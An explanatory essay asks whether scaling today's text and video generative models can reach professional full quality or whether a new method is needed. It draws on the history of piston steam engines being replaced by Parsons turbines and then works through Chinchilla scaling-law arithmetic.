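# Can current generative AI be scaled to full quality, or does it need a new method? The steam engine and turbine analogy

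## What does the question ask?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new text, images, sound or video. These models have improved quickly since about 2020, in large part because companies made them bigger and trained them on more data. Some people who follow the field expect that more computing power and data will be enough to produce fully professional work, such as a feature film or a novel that needs no major editing. Others expect this method to reach its limit first. They compare today's models to the piston steam engine, which engineers enlarged for decades until the turbine, a different machine, overtook it.

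### How a text model and a video model work

Text models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and their basic training consists of guessing the next token. Most companies keep the details of their best models secret, so the clearest examples come from teams that publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

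During training, the program reads a stretch of existing text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The error is about 0.7 when p is one half, about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and zero when p is 1. A standard procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of these numbers and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic papers and computer code. To generate text, the finished model takes the user's text, computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits both training and text generation into 200 lines of Python and remarks that "everything else is just efficiency".

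Video models mostly learn a different exercise, the removal of noise. Alibaba's Wan Team describes a typical case in *Wan* (2025). A small network first compresses each training clip, turning every four frames into one and shrinking height and width by a factor of eight. The program then blends the compressed clip with random noise:

mixture = t × clip + (1 − t) × noise

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1; at t = 0.3 the mixture is mostly noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a written description of the clip, and predicts the difference between clip and noise, which is the direction from one to the other. Its error is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the true one.

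To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise, computes a direction, moves a short way along it and feeds the result back in. The user's prompt steers every round, as *Beyond Few-Step Inference* (2026) explains, and the title of *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026) suggests that about 40 rounds are usual. A final network then expands the result into ordinary frames.

Language models generate text one token at a time, whereas most video models generate all the frames of a clip together. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes a system that combines the two approaches. Generating all the frames together takes a lot of computation. A five-second Wan clip at 1280 × 720 pixels comes to about 75,600 tokens, and the model relates each token to all the others, so doubling the clip's length quadruples this part of the work. At a million tokens, this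 part can take up to 95% of the training time. This is one reason why clips are short. *Why do AI video generators limit clip length to 8–10 seconds*, from the software vendor invideo, adds that long training videos are scarce and that providers want to control costs. As of August 2026, the longest single generation that invideo could document ran for 30 seconds.

Scaling a model means adding parameters, data or compute without changing the method. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and data is the material it learns from. Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run it. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 10²⁴ for Olmo 3's main training. Architecture is the way those calculations are arranged. Olmo 3 predicts tokens and Wan removes noise, but both use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and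 in which each part of the input draws on other parts through learned weights. Hardware is the machinery that does the calculations. Olmo 3 used a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips over about 56 days, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at 2.75 million dollars.

### The analogy

In a piston engine, steam pushes a piston back and forth inside a cylinder. For decades, builders got more power by making the cylinder larger or adding another. But the largest outputs came from turbines, in which steam turns bladed wheels directly. In the analogy, today's AI models are the piston engine, new data centres are the larger cylinders, and the turbine is some method that nobody has yet put into use. The analogy implies that steady improvement does not prove a method will reach the goal, and that the old method's rate of improvement cannot be used to predict when a new one will arrive. The analogy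 has no known author.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, discusses a similar analogy. Taller towers bring people closer to the moon, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but only a rocket gets there. Carlini used to find this persuasive but no longer does, because physics explains why towers and balloons fail, while nobody has found a comparable law for language models. People have proposed limits, but later models passed several of them. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know where the limit is. It is a weaker objection to the steam analogy, because a limit can exist before anyone finds it, and a machine can be outperformed by a better one without ever reaching its own limit.

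### What full quality means

Full quality means a complete work that meets the standard of skilled human professionals without human repair. The work must be whole, such as a film rather than a single scene. It doesn't have to be a masterpiece, but a paying client would have to accept it as competent. A person can commission the work, as a client briefs a studio, but cannot pick out the good takes, recut them or paint out an extra finger. A program may make four hundred clips and discard most of them, as long as it does so without human help.

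A ten-second clip of a woman crossing a kitchen, without a visible flaw, is within reach of current generative AI. *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026) reports a study by Runway, which makes video models, in which over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its five-second clips from real footage. The kitchen clip may well look professional, but a ninety-minute film is as long as 540 ten-second clips. Throughout the film, the woman has to keep the same face and coat, the kitchen window has to stay on the same wall, and the story has to develop. Even short clips can require human labour. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* reports that the agency Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips for an advertisement for the company Kalshi. People chose the 15 they could use, at best one in twenty, and assembled them with ordinary editing software.

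Text can reach full quality more easily, because a short report or a small computer program is already a whole work. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview from the news site Transformer, describes current language models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. The answer can therefore be yes for one medium and no for another in the same year.

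### Four sizes of change

"A new method" can mean almost anything from an extra week of training to a new kind of chip, so it helps to sort changes by size.

| Size of change | What stays as it was | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Everything except the quantities | GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters where GPT-2 had 1.5 billion |
| An added training stage or tool | The architecture and the basic training | A video model that gets extra training in planning |
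| A new architecture | The learning exercise | Transformers in place of older networks inside video models |
| A new learning principle or kind of hardware | Possibly only the goal | A system that learns by trial and error, without human examples |

*ViDecide* (2026) adds a stage of training to an existing Wan model with five billion parameters, so that the model makes a video segment by segment and stops when it reaches the end of a task, such as a Sokoban puzzle. A change of architecture goes deeper. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how transformers replaced the U-Net, an earlier type of network, in models whose task was still to remove noise.

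The boundaries between these sizes are vague. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek redesigned how tokens draw on one another for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and at a length of one million tokens the larger version needs 27% as many calculations per token as its predecessor. DeepSeek still calls the design a transformer, but someone else might call it a new architecture, and no fact about the model would settle which name is right.

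### What counts as a current method?

Reasoning models are the most disputed case. A reasoning model is a text model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues made one from the finished Olmo 3 base model. They trained it on worked examples of reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes successful attempts more likely. All this took about nine of the 56 days. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips produced an improved version, which scored 78.1% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The laboratory's previous model of the same size, with a very similar architecture but no such reasoning training, had scored 0.9%. The team had also changed the underlying data, so the comparison doesn't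 isolate the effect of the reasoning training, but the architecture can hardly explain so large a gap.

A reasoning model is therefore built by adding training stages to an old model, but others classify it differently. *DeepSeek-V4* credits reasoning models with "a new paradigm of test-time scaling", in which results improve when the finished model uses more compute on each answer. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, spoke in November 2024 of "a new scaling law", which makes reasoning sound like a continuation of scaling along a new axis. The critic Gary Marcus objected that the original scaling laws were supposed to be mathematical, predicting performance from parameters, data and compute. A commentary in Fortune (2025) called extra reasoning time "a new thing to try to scale" and doubted that it would be enough. Carlini left open whether reinforcement learning was the start of a series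 or a one-off trick.

Reinforcement learning can also sit at the far end of the table, as a new learning principle. In most current text models, it is an extra stage that refines abilities learned from human writing. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has founded a company to make it the source of the abilities, without any human examples, as Transformer reports.

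Systems that combine several models raise a similar problem, because one company treats adding something to an existing model as ordinary practice and another treats it as a rival approach. The video agent that invideo sells sends each shot to whichever outside model suits it and joins the results, which the company presents as the practical answer to short clips. Each component is an ordinary video model, so the agent can be seen as an added tool. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs also wants to join an existing model to something else, a procedure that manipulates explicit concepts, but Transformer lists that among the alternatives to scaling.

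Part of the dispute is therefore about what "current methods" means. Suppose that in 2029 an agent built from today's kinds of model delivers a complete film of professional standard. People who trusted scaling would say they had been right, but defenders of the analogy could reply that the agent was the turbine, meaning a new method. Carlini asks sceptics to write down in advance which achievement would change their minds, and it is useful to define "method" in advance too. Here, a method shift means replacing one working principle with another. A new learning principle counts, but larger models and added stages or tools do not. A new architecture counts if it makes the system work in a different way, but not if the system only does the same thing faster.

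### Three separate forecasts

The steam analogy combines three forecasts: whether the present method will stall short of full quality, what will succeed it, and when. A person can be confident about one without having a view on the others. Carlini suspects that some fundamental obstacle will get in the way of exponential progress but admits to having no idea what it is. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. LeCun also names a successor, systems built around a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation changes, including after an action. Scaling could fall short as LeCun predicts even if world models don't turn out to be the successor.

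One of these forecasts can also be right when another is wrong. A successor may overtake a method that is still improving, or a method may stall and have no replacement for a generation. The timing can be wrong too. Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that investors who bet against scaling while Nvidia's shares rose roughly 800% from 2022 may be "directionally correct on the technical limitations while the timing remains treacherous". Such investors can lose money even if they are right about the limitations.

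Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. His estimate applies to the first forecast and doesn't include a candidate idea or a date. Both his estimate and LeCun's doubts are about general intelligence, so they are only partly relevant to full quality, since a model might make a good film well before it could do everything a person can.

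The forecasts could also be linked, because enlarged models could fall short of full quality and still be good enough at research to find the method that replaces them, as if the piston engine had designed the turbine. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, raised this idea with Transformer and does not expect it to happen soon. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

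## What happened when turbines replaced piston steam engines?

The change from piston steam engines to turbines took twenty years in British power stations. Charles Parsons, a junior partner in an engineering firm at Gateshead in northern England, built his first steam turbine in 1884. It needed 50% more steam than a good piston engine to produce the same electricity. In 1904, a station at Greenwich installed the last new piston steam engine ordered by any British central power station. *Evolution of the Parsons Land Steam Turbine* (Horseman, 2019) covers those years in detail. Geoff Horseman was chief turbine engineer at the works Parsons founded, so his comparisons with rival machines need checking against other records where these exist.

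### Why pistons limit speed and size

A piston engine works in strokes. A valve lets steam from the boiler into one end of a cylinder, the steam pushes the piston to the other end, and a rod and crank turn that push into rotation. Then another valve releases the spent steam while fresh steam drives the piston back. Large engines let the steam expand twice, first in a high-pressure cylinder and then in a wider low-pressure one. The steam then goes to a condenser, a cold chamber where it turns back into water, leaving a partial vacuum so that little pressure resists the piston.

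The piston stops twice in every turn, and the rod has to drag it to a halt and pull it back the other way. The peak force is roughly

force = m × ω² × r

where m is the mass of the moving parts, r is half the length of the stroke and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. Because ω is squared, doubling the speed quadruples the force. Scientific American's *The Interborough Power Plant* (1904) gives the dimensions of the engines that powered New York's first subway: a stroke of 60 inches, at 75 turns a minute. That works out at about 47 newtons for every kilogram of piston and rod, nearly five times its weight. At 1,500 turns a minute, an ordinary speed for a turbine, the force would be 400 times as great and would tear an engine of that size apart.

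Enlarging the engine makes this worse. Suppose a builder doubles every dimension. The moving parts become eight times as heavy and travel twice as far, so at the same rotation speed it takes sixteen times the force to move them back and forth, but the rods have only four times the cross-section to bear it. To keep the stress on the rods the same, the larger engine has to turn half as fast, so it produces four times the power with eight times the metal.

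Turbines follow the same rule. Horseman uses it to judge a 6-megawatt turbine at 1,500 turns a minute about as demanding to build as a 13.5-megawatt one at 1,000. The advantage of turbines over piston engines is the speed of the steam inside them. The subway engine's pistons moved at an average of 3.8 metres a second. In a turbine ordered in 1908 and made by Parsons's company for a Sydney power station, the surface of the shaft moved at up to 66 metres a second. The steam moved faster still, so far more of it could pass through an opening of a given size.

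Piston engines also make poor use of low-pressure steam. Steam expands as its pressure falls, and in early turbines with condensers it left with over 100 times the volume it had at the inlet. A piston engine needs a cylinder large enough to hold the expanded steam. The subway engine's low-pressure cylinders were more than two metres across, yet had only about four times the capacity of the high-pressure ones. Large piston engines therefore released steam while it could still do work, at around two thirds of atmospheric pressure by Horseman's account, against 3 to 7% for turbines. The guarantee for the subway engines was based on a much better vacuum, about 13% of atmospheric pressure, so Horseman's figure either does not apply to the best engines or describes the steam as the exhaust valve opens.

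### Why a steam turbine has to spin fast

In a turbine, steam flows between fixed blades, where it loses pressure and gains speed. It then meets moving blades on a shaft, which deflect the flow and take up its momentum. No part has to stop and reverse, as a piston does. In *The Steam Turbine*, Parsons put the best blade speed at one-half to three-quarters of the steam's speed. If the blades move much more slowly, the steam leaves with a good part of its energy unused.

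Steam is so light that it has to move very fast to carry much energy. James Watt worked this out in 1784, after hearing of a rival engine meant to be spun by jets of steam, like a lawn sprinkler. Technics History's *Steam Revolution* recounts that Watt calculated the jets would have to leave the rotor at 1,300 feet per second (about 400 metres per second) and concluded that the rival posed little threat. By Parsons's rule, a wheel one foot across would then have to make at least 12,400 turns a minute, and nobody in 1784 could build such a wheel.

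Watt was right about a single jet, but a designer can let the pressure fall in small steps. The energy of moving steam rises with the square of its speed, so if n steps share the energy equally, the steam in each needs only 1/√n of the speed. With 25 steps, Watt's 1,300 feet per second falls to 260, and the one-foot wheel can run at about 2,500 turns a minute. Parsons did this by setting many rings of blades one behind another on the same shaft. His first machine was small, producing 7.5 kilowatts, and still ran at 18,000 turns a minute. Piston engines of the day typically ran at 200, so his ran 90 times as fast, not 900 times as Horseman says.

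The Swedish engineer Gustaf de Laval instead kept the single large drop in pressure, let the rotor make tens of thousands of turns a minute, and used gears to bring the speed down. According to Grace's Guide, an encyclopaedia of British industry, so high a speed limits the diameter of the wheel and therefore the turbine's power. De Laval's bearings and gears also could not withstand the most efficient speed. Most later steam turbines followed Parsons's design.

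### Why the idea waited until the 1880s

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria made a sphere spun by jets of steam. Giovanni Branca published a drawing of a steam jet turning a paddle wheel in 1629. By the 1880s, inventors had obtained many hundreds of patents on steam turbines, and some American workshops ran circular saws and cotton gins from spinning arms that worked like Hero's sphere. But none of these machines produced much power or generated electricity.

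The theory behind the steam turbine came from water power. In 1767 the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda stated that water should enter a wheel without shock and leave it without speed, since any speed it keeps is energy the wheel has not captured. Jean-Victor Poncelet applied this in the 1820s by curving the vanes, and Benoît Fourneyron won a prize in 1833 for a water turbine. One he installed in the Black Forest in 1837 produced 60 horsepower at 80% efficiency with a rotor that was a foot across and weighed 40 pounds. Parsons studied water turbines and treated his steam turbine as a long series of them, each using a small part of the pressure.

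Good steam turbines came half a century after good water turbines. Technics History attributes the delay to the precision that steam requires. Dozens of inventors, including the engine designer Richard Trevithick, tried to build a steam turbine by trial and error and failed. Success required mathematical analysis, and then steels and machine tools that manufacturers could not supply until late in the nineteenth century.

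Engineers had also lacked a use for high speed. Mills and pumps did not need a shaft that turned thousands of times a minute, but electric generators had to turn several times as fast as a typical steam engine, and the belts that made up the difference wasted energy. Parsons's employers had put him to work on electric lighting. De Laval, who patented a turbine in 1882, two years before Parsons built his, made cream separators, which spin milk to separate out the fat. Both men could buy the same new steels and had a machine to drive that had to spin fast, so it is not very surprising that they developed turbines at about the same time.

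### Why customers bought the worse machine

Engineers nicknamed the first Parsons turbines "steam eaters". The table gives the steam each machine used per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Hotter steam at higher pressure carries more usable energy, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Machine | Output | Steam per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | A good piston engine | varied | about 18 kg |
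| Mid-1880s | First Parsons turbines | up to 7.5 kW | about 27 kg |
| 1888 | Parsons turbine with curved blades | 32 kW | about 21 kg |
| 1891 | Cambridge turbine, the first with a condenser | 120 kW | about the same as a piston engine of that size |
| 1900 | Turbines for Elberfeld, Germany | 1,250 kW | 8.6 kg |
| 1901 | New York piston engines | 5,000 kW | 7.9 kg |
| 1903–06 | Turbines at Carville, Newcastle | 3,500 kW | 7 kg, later 6 kg |
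| 1915 | New York turbines | 30,000 kW | 5.2 kg |

Most of the early buyers were shipowners who wanted electric light. The turbine was compact enough to suit a ship's limited space. It also cost less than a piston engine, needed fewer attendants and put no oil into the steam. It was more reliable than piston engines, which could break down almost daily. Its steady voltage made lamps, which were expensive then, last longer. The turbine burned more coal, but for a ship with a few dozen lights that mattered less than these advantages.

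On land, the turbine won an important order because piston engines were too noisy. The Manchester Square power station in London had ten piston engines, and in the early 1890s its neighbours went to court over the vibration. The owners tried to quieten the engines and failed. In 1894 they ordered a 350-kilowatt turbine, which solved the problem, and the company later ordered more. Operators also found that a Parsons turbine could lose several rows of blades and still run for months at full output, whereas water from the boiler usually wrecked a piston engine at once. By the beginning of 1896, Parsons had supplied 623 turbine generators.

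Legal and commercial obstacles may have delayed Parsons. A British law of 1882 let local authorities take over a power station cheaply after 21 years, which discouraged people from building them until Parliament amended the law in 1888. That year Parsons designed a 500-kilowatt turbine, knowing that larger turbines would waste less steam, but his partners declined to build it. They kept his patents when he left in 1889, so until 1894 he had to build turbines in which the steam flowed outwards from the shaft. His original design, in which the steam flowed along the shaft, was about 12% more efficient. The Cambridge turbine matched a piston engine despite using the less efficient design.

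Even after Cambridge, piston engines still dominated British power stations for most of the 1890s. The clearest comparison came at Neptune Bank in Newcastle, where a 1,500-kilowatt turbine started work in 1902 beside three 800-kilowatt piston engines. The shipping line Cunard had set up a committee to choose engines for two new liners. The committee found the turbine 23% more efficient than the piston engines at full load, and Cunard chose turbines for both ships.

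### The largest piston engines

While Cunard's committee was at work, New York was installing what may have been the largest steam engines ever built. The company that ran the city's elevated railways put eight in its 74th Street power station in 1901, and the subway's power station at 59th Street received nine of similar design. Each engine was normally rated at 7,500 to 8,000 horsepower but could deliver 12,000 if pushed. An engine and its generator together weighed 720 tons.

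The 74th Street piston engines used 7.9 kilograms of steam per kilowatt-hour, less than the Elberfeld turbines, which Horseman describes as unequalled by any other type of steam engine. Piston engines were therefore still improving in 1901, and the largest could compete with turbines. According to Technics History, it is hard to judge how much further builders could have improved them, because the turbine overtook them first.

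By 1915 the elevated railway needed more power, and its engineers began to replace half the engines at 74th Street with three turbines of 30,000 kilowatts (40,000 horsepower) each. Henry Stott, who was in charge of the company's power supply, compared the two machines in a 1916 talk, reprinted alongside the Scientific American article. Each turbine took up the floor space of one old engine and produced six times the engine's rated output from the same eight boilers. The engines had cost about 40 dollars per kilowatt, including generator and condenser, and the turbines cost about 9. The station's coal consumption fell from 2.5 to 1.5 pounds per kilowatt-hour.

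A turbine works well on the low-pressure steam leaving a piston engine, so the subway company used the two together. By 1911, according to *The Railway Power Stations of New York City*, a history on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, five of the nine engines at 59th Street had exhaust-steam turbines attached. Each turbine drove a 7,500-kilowatt generator and doubled the output of its engine. For some time the station had power to spare, and in 1917 it began selling the surplus to a railway in Brooklyn. Three 30,000-kilowatt turbines arrived in 1922, but all nine engines were still there in reserve in 1940, and the five with turbines attached lasted into the 1950s.

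These hybrids make it harder to distinguish adding a tool from changing the method. The company kept its old engines, but the turbine it added worked on the new principle and supplied half the power. Someone in 1911 could reasonably have described the result as a better piston engine or as the arrival of the turbine.

### Bramwell's prophecy

In 1881, Sir Frederick Bramwell, one of the most respected engineers in Victorian Britain, expected a great future for gas engines, which burn their fuel inside the cylinder. Speaking at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, he doubted that people meeting fifty years later would speak of the steam engine except as "a curiosity to be found in a museum". He repeated the forecast in 1888 and, shortly before he died in 1903, gave the Association money for a lecture about it in 1931. Sir Alfred Ewing gave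 the lecture, and Nature (1931) printed it.

Bramwell qualified his prediction with "in all probability", but the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *1874-1875*, a short biography, omits the qualification and reports that he predicted steam engines would survive only in museums.

Ewing concluded that Bramwell's prophecy had largely failed, but Bramwell was partly right that the steam engine of his day would be displaced. In 1881 "steam engine" in practice meant a piston engine, and by 1930 piston steam engines made up only 2.4% of the generating capacity of British power stations. On the railways, however, piston steam locomotives still did most of the hauling.

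He was mostly wrong about the successor. Steam turbines made up 95% of that capacity, and oil and gas engines together made up 1.5%. Internal combustion had won on the roads and in the air, where steam had hardly competed. Neither steam nor internal combustion had yet won at sea, where more than half the merchant tonnage launched in 1930 had diesel engines but the largest and fastest liners used turbines.

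No single year marks the end of the piston steam engine. It was obsolete in power stations by 1904, long before Bramwell's deadline, but it remained in use on the railways for decades after the deadline.

Bramwell's mistake was reasonable. Ewing explained that engineers in 1881 saw the gas engine as a young machine of unknown promise and the steam engine as an old one whose limits they knew, and that nobody expected steam to change. Parsons built his turbine in 1884, but people were slow to see its importance. A 1904 obituary, reproduced in Grace's Guide's *Frederick Joseph Bramwell*, said the prophecy was likely to come true in spirit and pointed to gas engines of 1,000 horsepower. That same year, British power stations installed their last piston steam engine, as turbines were already taking over.

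Other experts' forecasts were no more reliable overall. Gizmodo's *Future of Steam (1889)* reproduces a newspaper report about Professor Thurston of Cornell University, who expected the steam engine to keep improving and gas engines to suit only small industries. For power stations, this was a better forecast than Bramwell's if a turbine counts as an improved steam engine. In 1931, Ewing described a new liner with 48 main diesel cylinders, argued that a cylinder soon reaches its safe size limit, and doubted that such arrangements would last. Diesel engines went on to power most of the world's large merchant ships.

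### How well does the analogy fit?

The progress of piston steam engines was a poor guide to how soon they would be replaced, which supports the analogy's main warning. In 1901 piston engines were growing, improving and attracting large orders, but the turbines that would displace them were already on sale.

It can also be hard to identify a successor early. In a fair test of fuel economy in 1885, the turbine would have done much worse than piston engines, and it was one of hundreds of patented designs, most of which failed. A new kind of generative model could likewise start out worse than today's and still turn out to be the better method. But many designs that start out worse never succeed, and people judging new models now lack the hindsight of those who tell the steam story.

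Turbines gained more from size than piston engines did, so switching to them was not an alternative to building bigger. Parsons's largest turbine grew from 7.5 kilowatts in 1884 to about 1,230 kilowatts in 1894, and by 1915 New York had 30,000-kilowatt turbines. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues more generally that new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue once the old paradigm stopped turning scale into results efficiently. The essay argues that language models have not reached that point, and that the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm until they do. If scaling did stall, it predicts that the laboratories would spend a few months trying out proposals they already have, then carry on from where they left off.

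The history of steam supports the idea that a new method can overtake an old one better than it supports a timetable of a few months. Parsons started work on his turbine while piston engines were still improving. He needed seven years to match them and about eighteen to beat them clearly in a large power station. The delay in AI may well be shorter, because programmers can replace a model faster than a railway can replace its engines. But a few months seems optimistic if the new method starts out worse than the old one, as the turbine did.

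The analogy is weaker on whether generative AI has a ceiling. An engineer in 1900 could calculate from the weight of a piston and the volume of the steam why a much larger piston engine would be slow, heavy and wasteful. As Carlini objects, nobody has a comparable law for language models. Even a correct calculation can mislead, though. Watt's figures on the turbine were sound but covered only one way of building it, so they counted against a machine that eventually replaced the piston engine.

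Power is also easy to measure. Engineers who disagreed about a turbine could weigh the steam it used and measure its output in kilowatts. Buyers also cared about noise and breakdowns, which they could observe. No instrument measures whether a film meets professional standards, and competent judges may disagree, so it could be hard to establish that one method had overtaken another.

The power of several engines can also be added together. A railway that needed more power than one piston engine could supply bought eight or nine, so the limit on each engine made large amounts of power expensive and bulky, but not impossible. Quality doesn't add up this way, since ten mediocre films don't make a good one. Producing many versions helps only if the program or a person can tell which is best. The steam analogy can't show whether generative models have a quality ceiling, but if they do, it could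 be harder to get around than the one engine builders faced.

Piston steam engines had more than one successor, although the analogy includes only the turbine. Turbines took over in power stations and fast liners, while petrol engines, which also have pistons, took over on the roads. Current generative AI could likewise have different successors for text, images and video.

### Other lessons that people draw from steam

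Sepp Hochreiter, a machine-learning researcher at Johannes Kepler University Linz, uses steam for a different purpose, to illustrate three phases of technological change. *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names them as basic development, scaling up and industrialisation. According to the university's summary, the variety of methods is high in the first phase, low in the second and medium in the third. Hochreiter places large language models in the scaling phase and argues that they have not fundamentally advanced AI. He expects more variety as AI moves into industry. He made the same case in *Toward Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the Wilhelm Exner Medal's *The Laureate's Lecture 2025* (2025) announced a talk by him on the three phases.

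Hochreiter's history of steam runs from Hero to Watt and the stationary engines of the nineteenth century, but leaves out the turbine. It therefore describes one machine maturing and finding more uses, and gives no reason to expect another to replace it. Developments after 1880 do support his point about variety, since gas, petrol and diesel engines and the turbine all emerged within about fifteen years. Hochreiter also has a stake in the argument, because his slides promote xLSTM, an alternative to the transformer, and NXAI, a company that develops it for industry.

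Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up funder Y Combinator, says that language models in their current form may not be able to do everything, but he predicts that AI has enough momentum for this not to matter. He compares them to beam engines, early steam engines in which the piston rocks a heavy beam whose other end works a pump or turns a wheel. Beam engines couldn't do everything either, he writes, but they were "enough to set off the Industrial Revolution". AIgazine, a news site, takes this to mean that a technology only has to be useful enough to pay for its next generation.

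Steam history gives that reading some support, because the turbine depended on steels and machine tools from an industrial economy that earlier steam engines had helped to build. Graham's reply is an effective argument against the view that a ceiling would make today's models unimportant. It does not help settle whether those models can produce a film that needs no repair, and he allows that there may be things they cannot do. Momentum also does not guarantee a quick successor. More than 150 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's beam engine of 1712 and Parsons's turbine.

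## How do models improve with scale, and does the mathematics show a ceiling?

The scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute, is the closest thing AI has to the calculations that showed the limits of piston engines. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure each one's error, and fit a curve to the results. Engineers derived the forces on a piston rod from the laws of mechanics, but the scaling curve comes only from these measurements, so it may fail outside the range that the researchers tested.

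### The case for scaling

The best-known argument for relying on compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A program with human knowledge built in may do better for a few years, but machines become much faster in that time, and a more general program that can use the added speed overtakes it.

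Supporters of the scaling hypothesis expect neural networks trained on a simple task to keep getting more capable as developers enlarge them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, formulated a version in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis and told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he still holds it. Besides size, his list of what matters includes broad, good data, long training, numerical stability and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. He counts reinforcement learning as one such goal.

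Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in June 2026 that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Three months earlier, he had bet that researchers would find another architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over the networks before it. The two statements are compatible, since scaling can still improve models even if a better architecture would increase the gains from it. Marcus, however, took the earlier statement as a retreat from scaling in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*.

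Other prominent researchers doubt that scaling has much left to offer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs went further in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), saying that "scaling laws are broken now". The newspaper also lists Sutton among the doubters. This doesn't necessarily contradict his Bitter Lesson, which argued for general methods that use computation well, because next-token prediction may not be the best of those methods. A person can accept the Bitter Lesson and still expect a new method to make better use of scale, as the turbine made better use of size than the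 piston engine did.

### A formula for the error

The most widely used scaling law for text comes from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

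L is the model's average error per token, the same −log p that training reduces. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to experimental results. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training. These terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. If α is 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters cut the size term to 45% of what it was. E, the irreducible loss, is the error that would remain with infinite size and data.

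The formula helps developers decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a larger model has to be trained on less data. A 2020 scaling law had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as their laboratory's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

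The advice was sound, but some of the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula. Their constants matched the data clearly better. A member of Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla.

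Even that figure is best only for minimising error on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model for much longer because it costs less to run afterwards. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

### Ten times the size and ten times the data

For Chinchilla, the refitted constants give a size term of 482.01 / (70 billion)^0.3478, or about 0.081, and a data term of 2,085.43 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or about 0.075. Adding E gives a predicted error of 1.974. The table also gives the prediction with the original constants, and for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

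| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted error | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted error, size and data × 10 | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| Gain | 0.115 | 0.088 |

The larger model needs a hundred times the compute. With the refitted constants, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 13.9% for the smaller model to 15.2% for the larger one, and no amount of scaling could raise it above 16.2%. A second hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the error by only 0.039. Each halving of the gap between the error and E takes about 50 times as much compute as the one before.

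A gain of 0.088 per token adds up over a long text. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the larger model assigns the real text a probability about 10³⁸ times as high as the smaller one does. Small differences in average error can therefore reflect large differences in how well a model predicts a long text.

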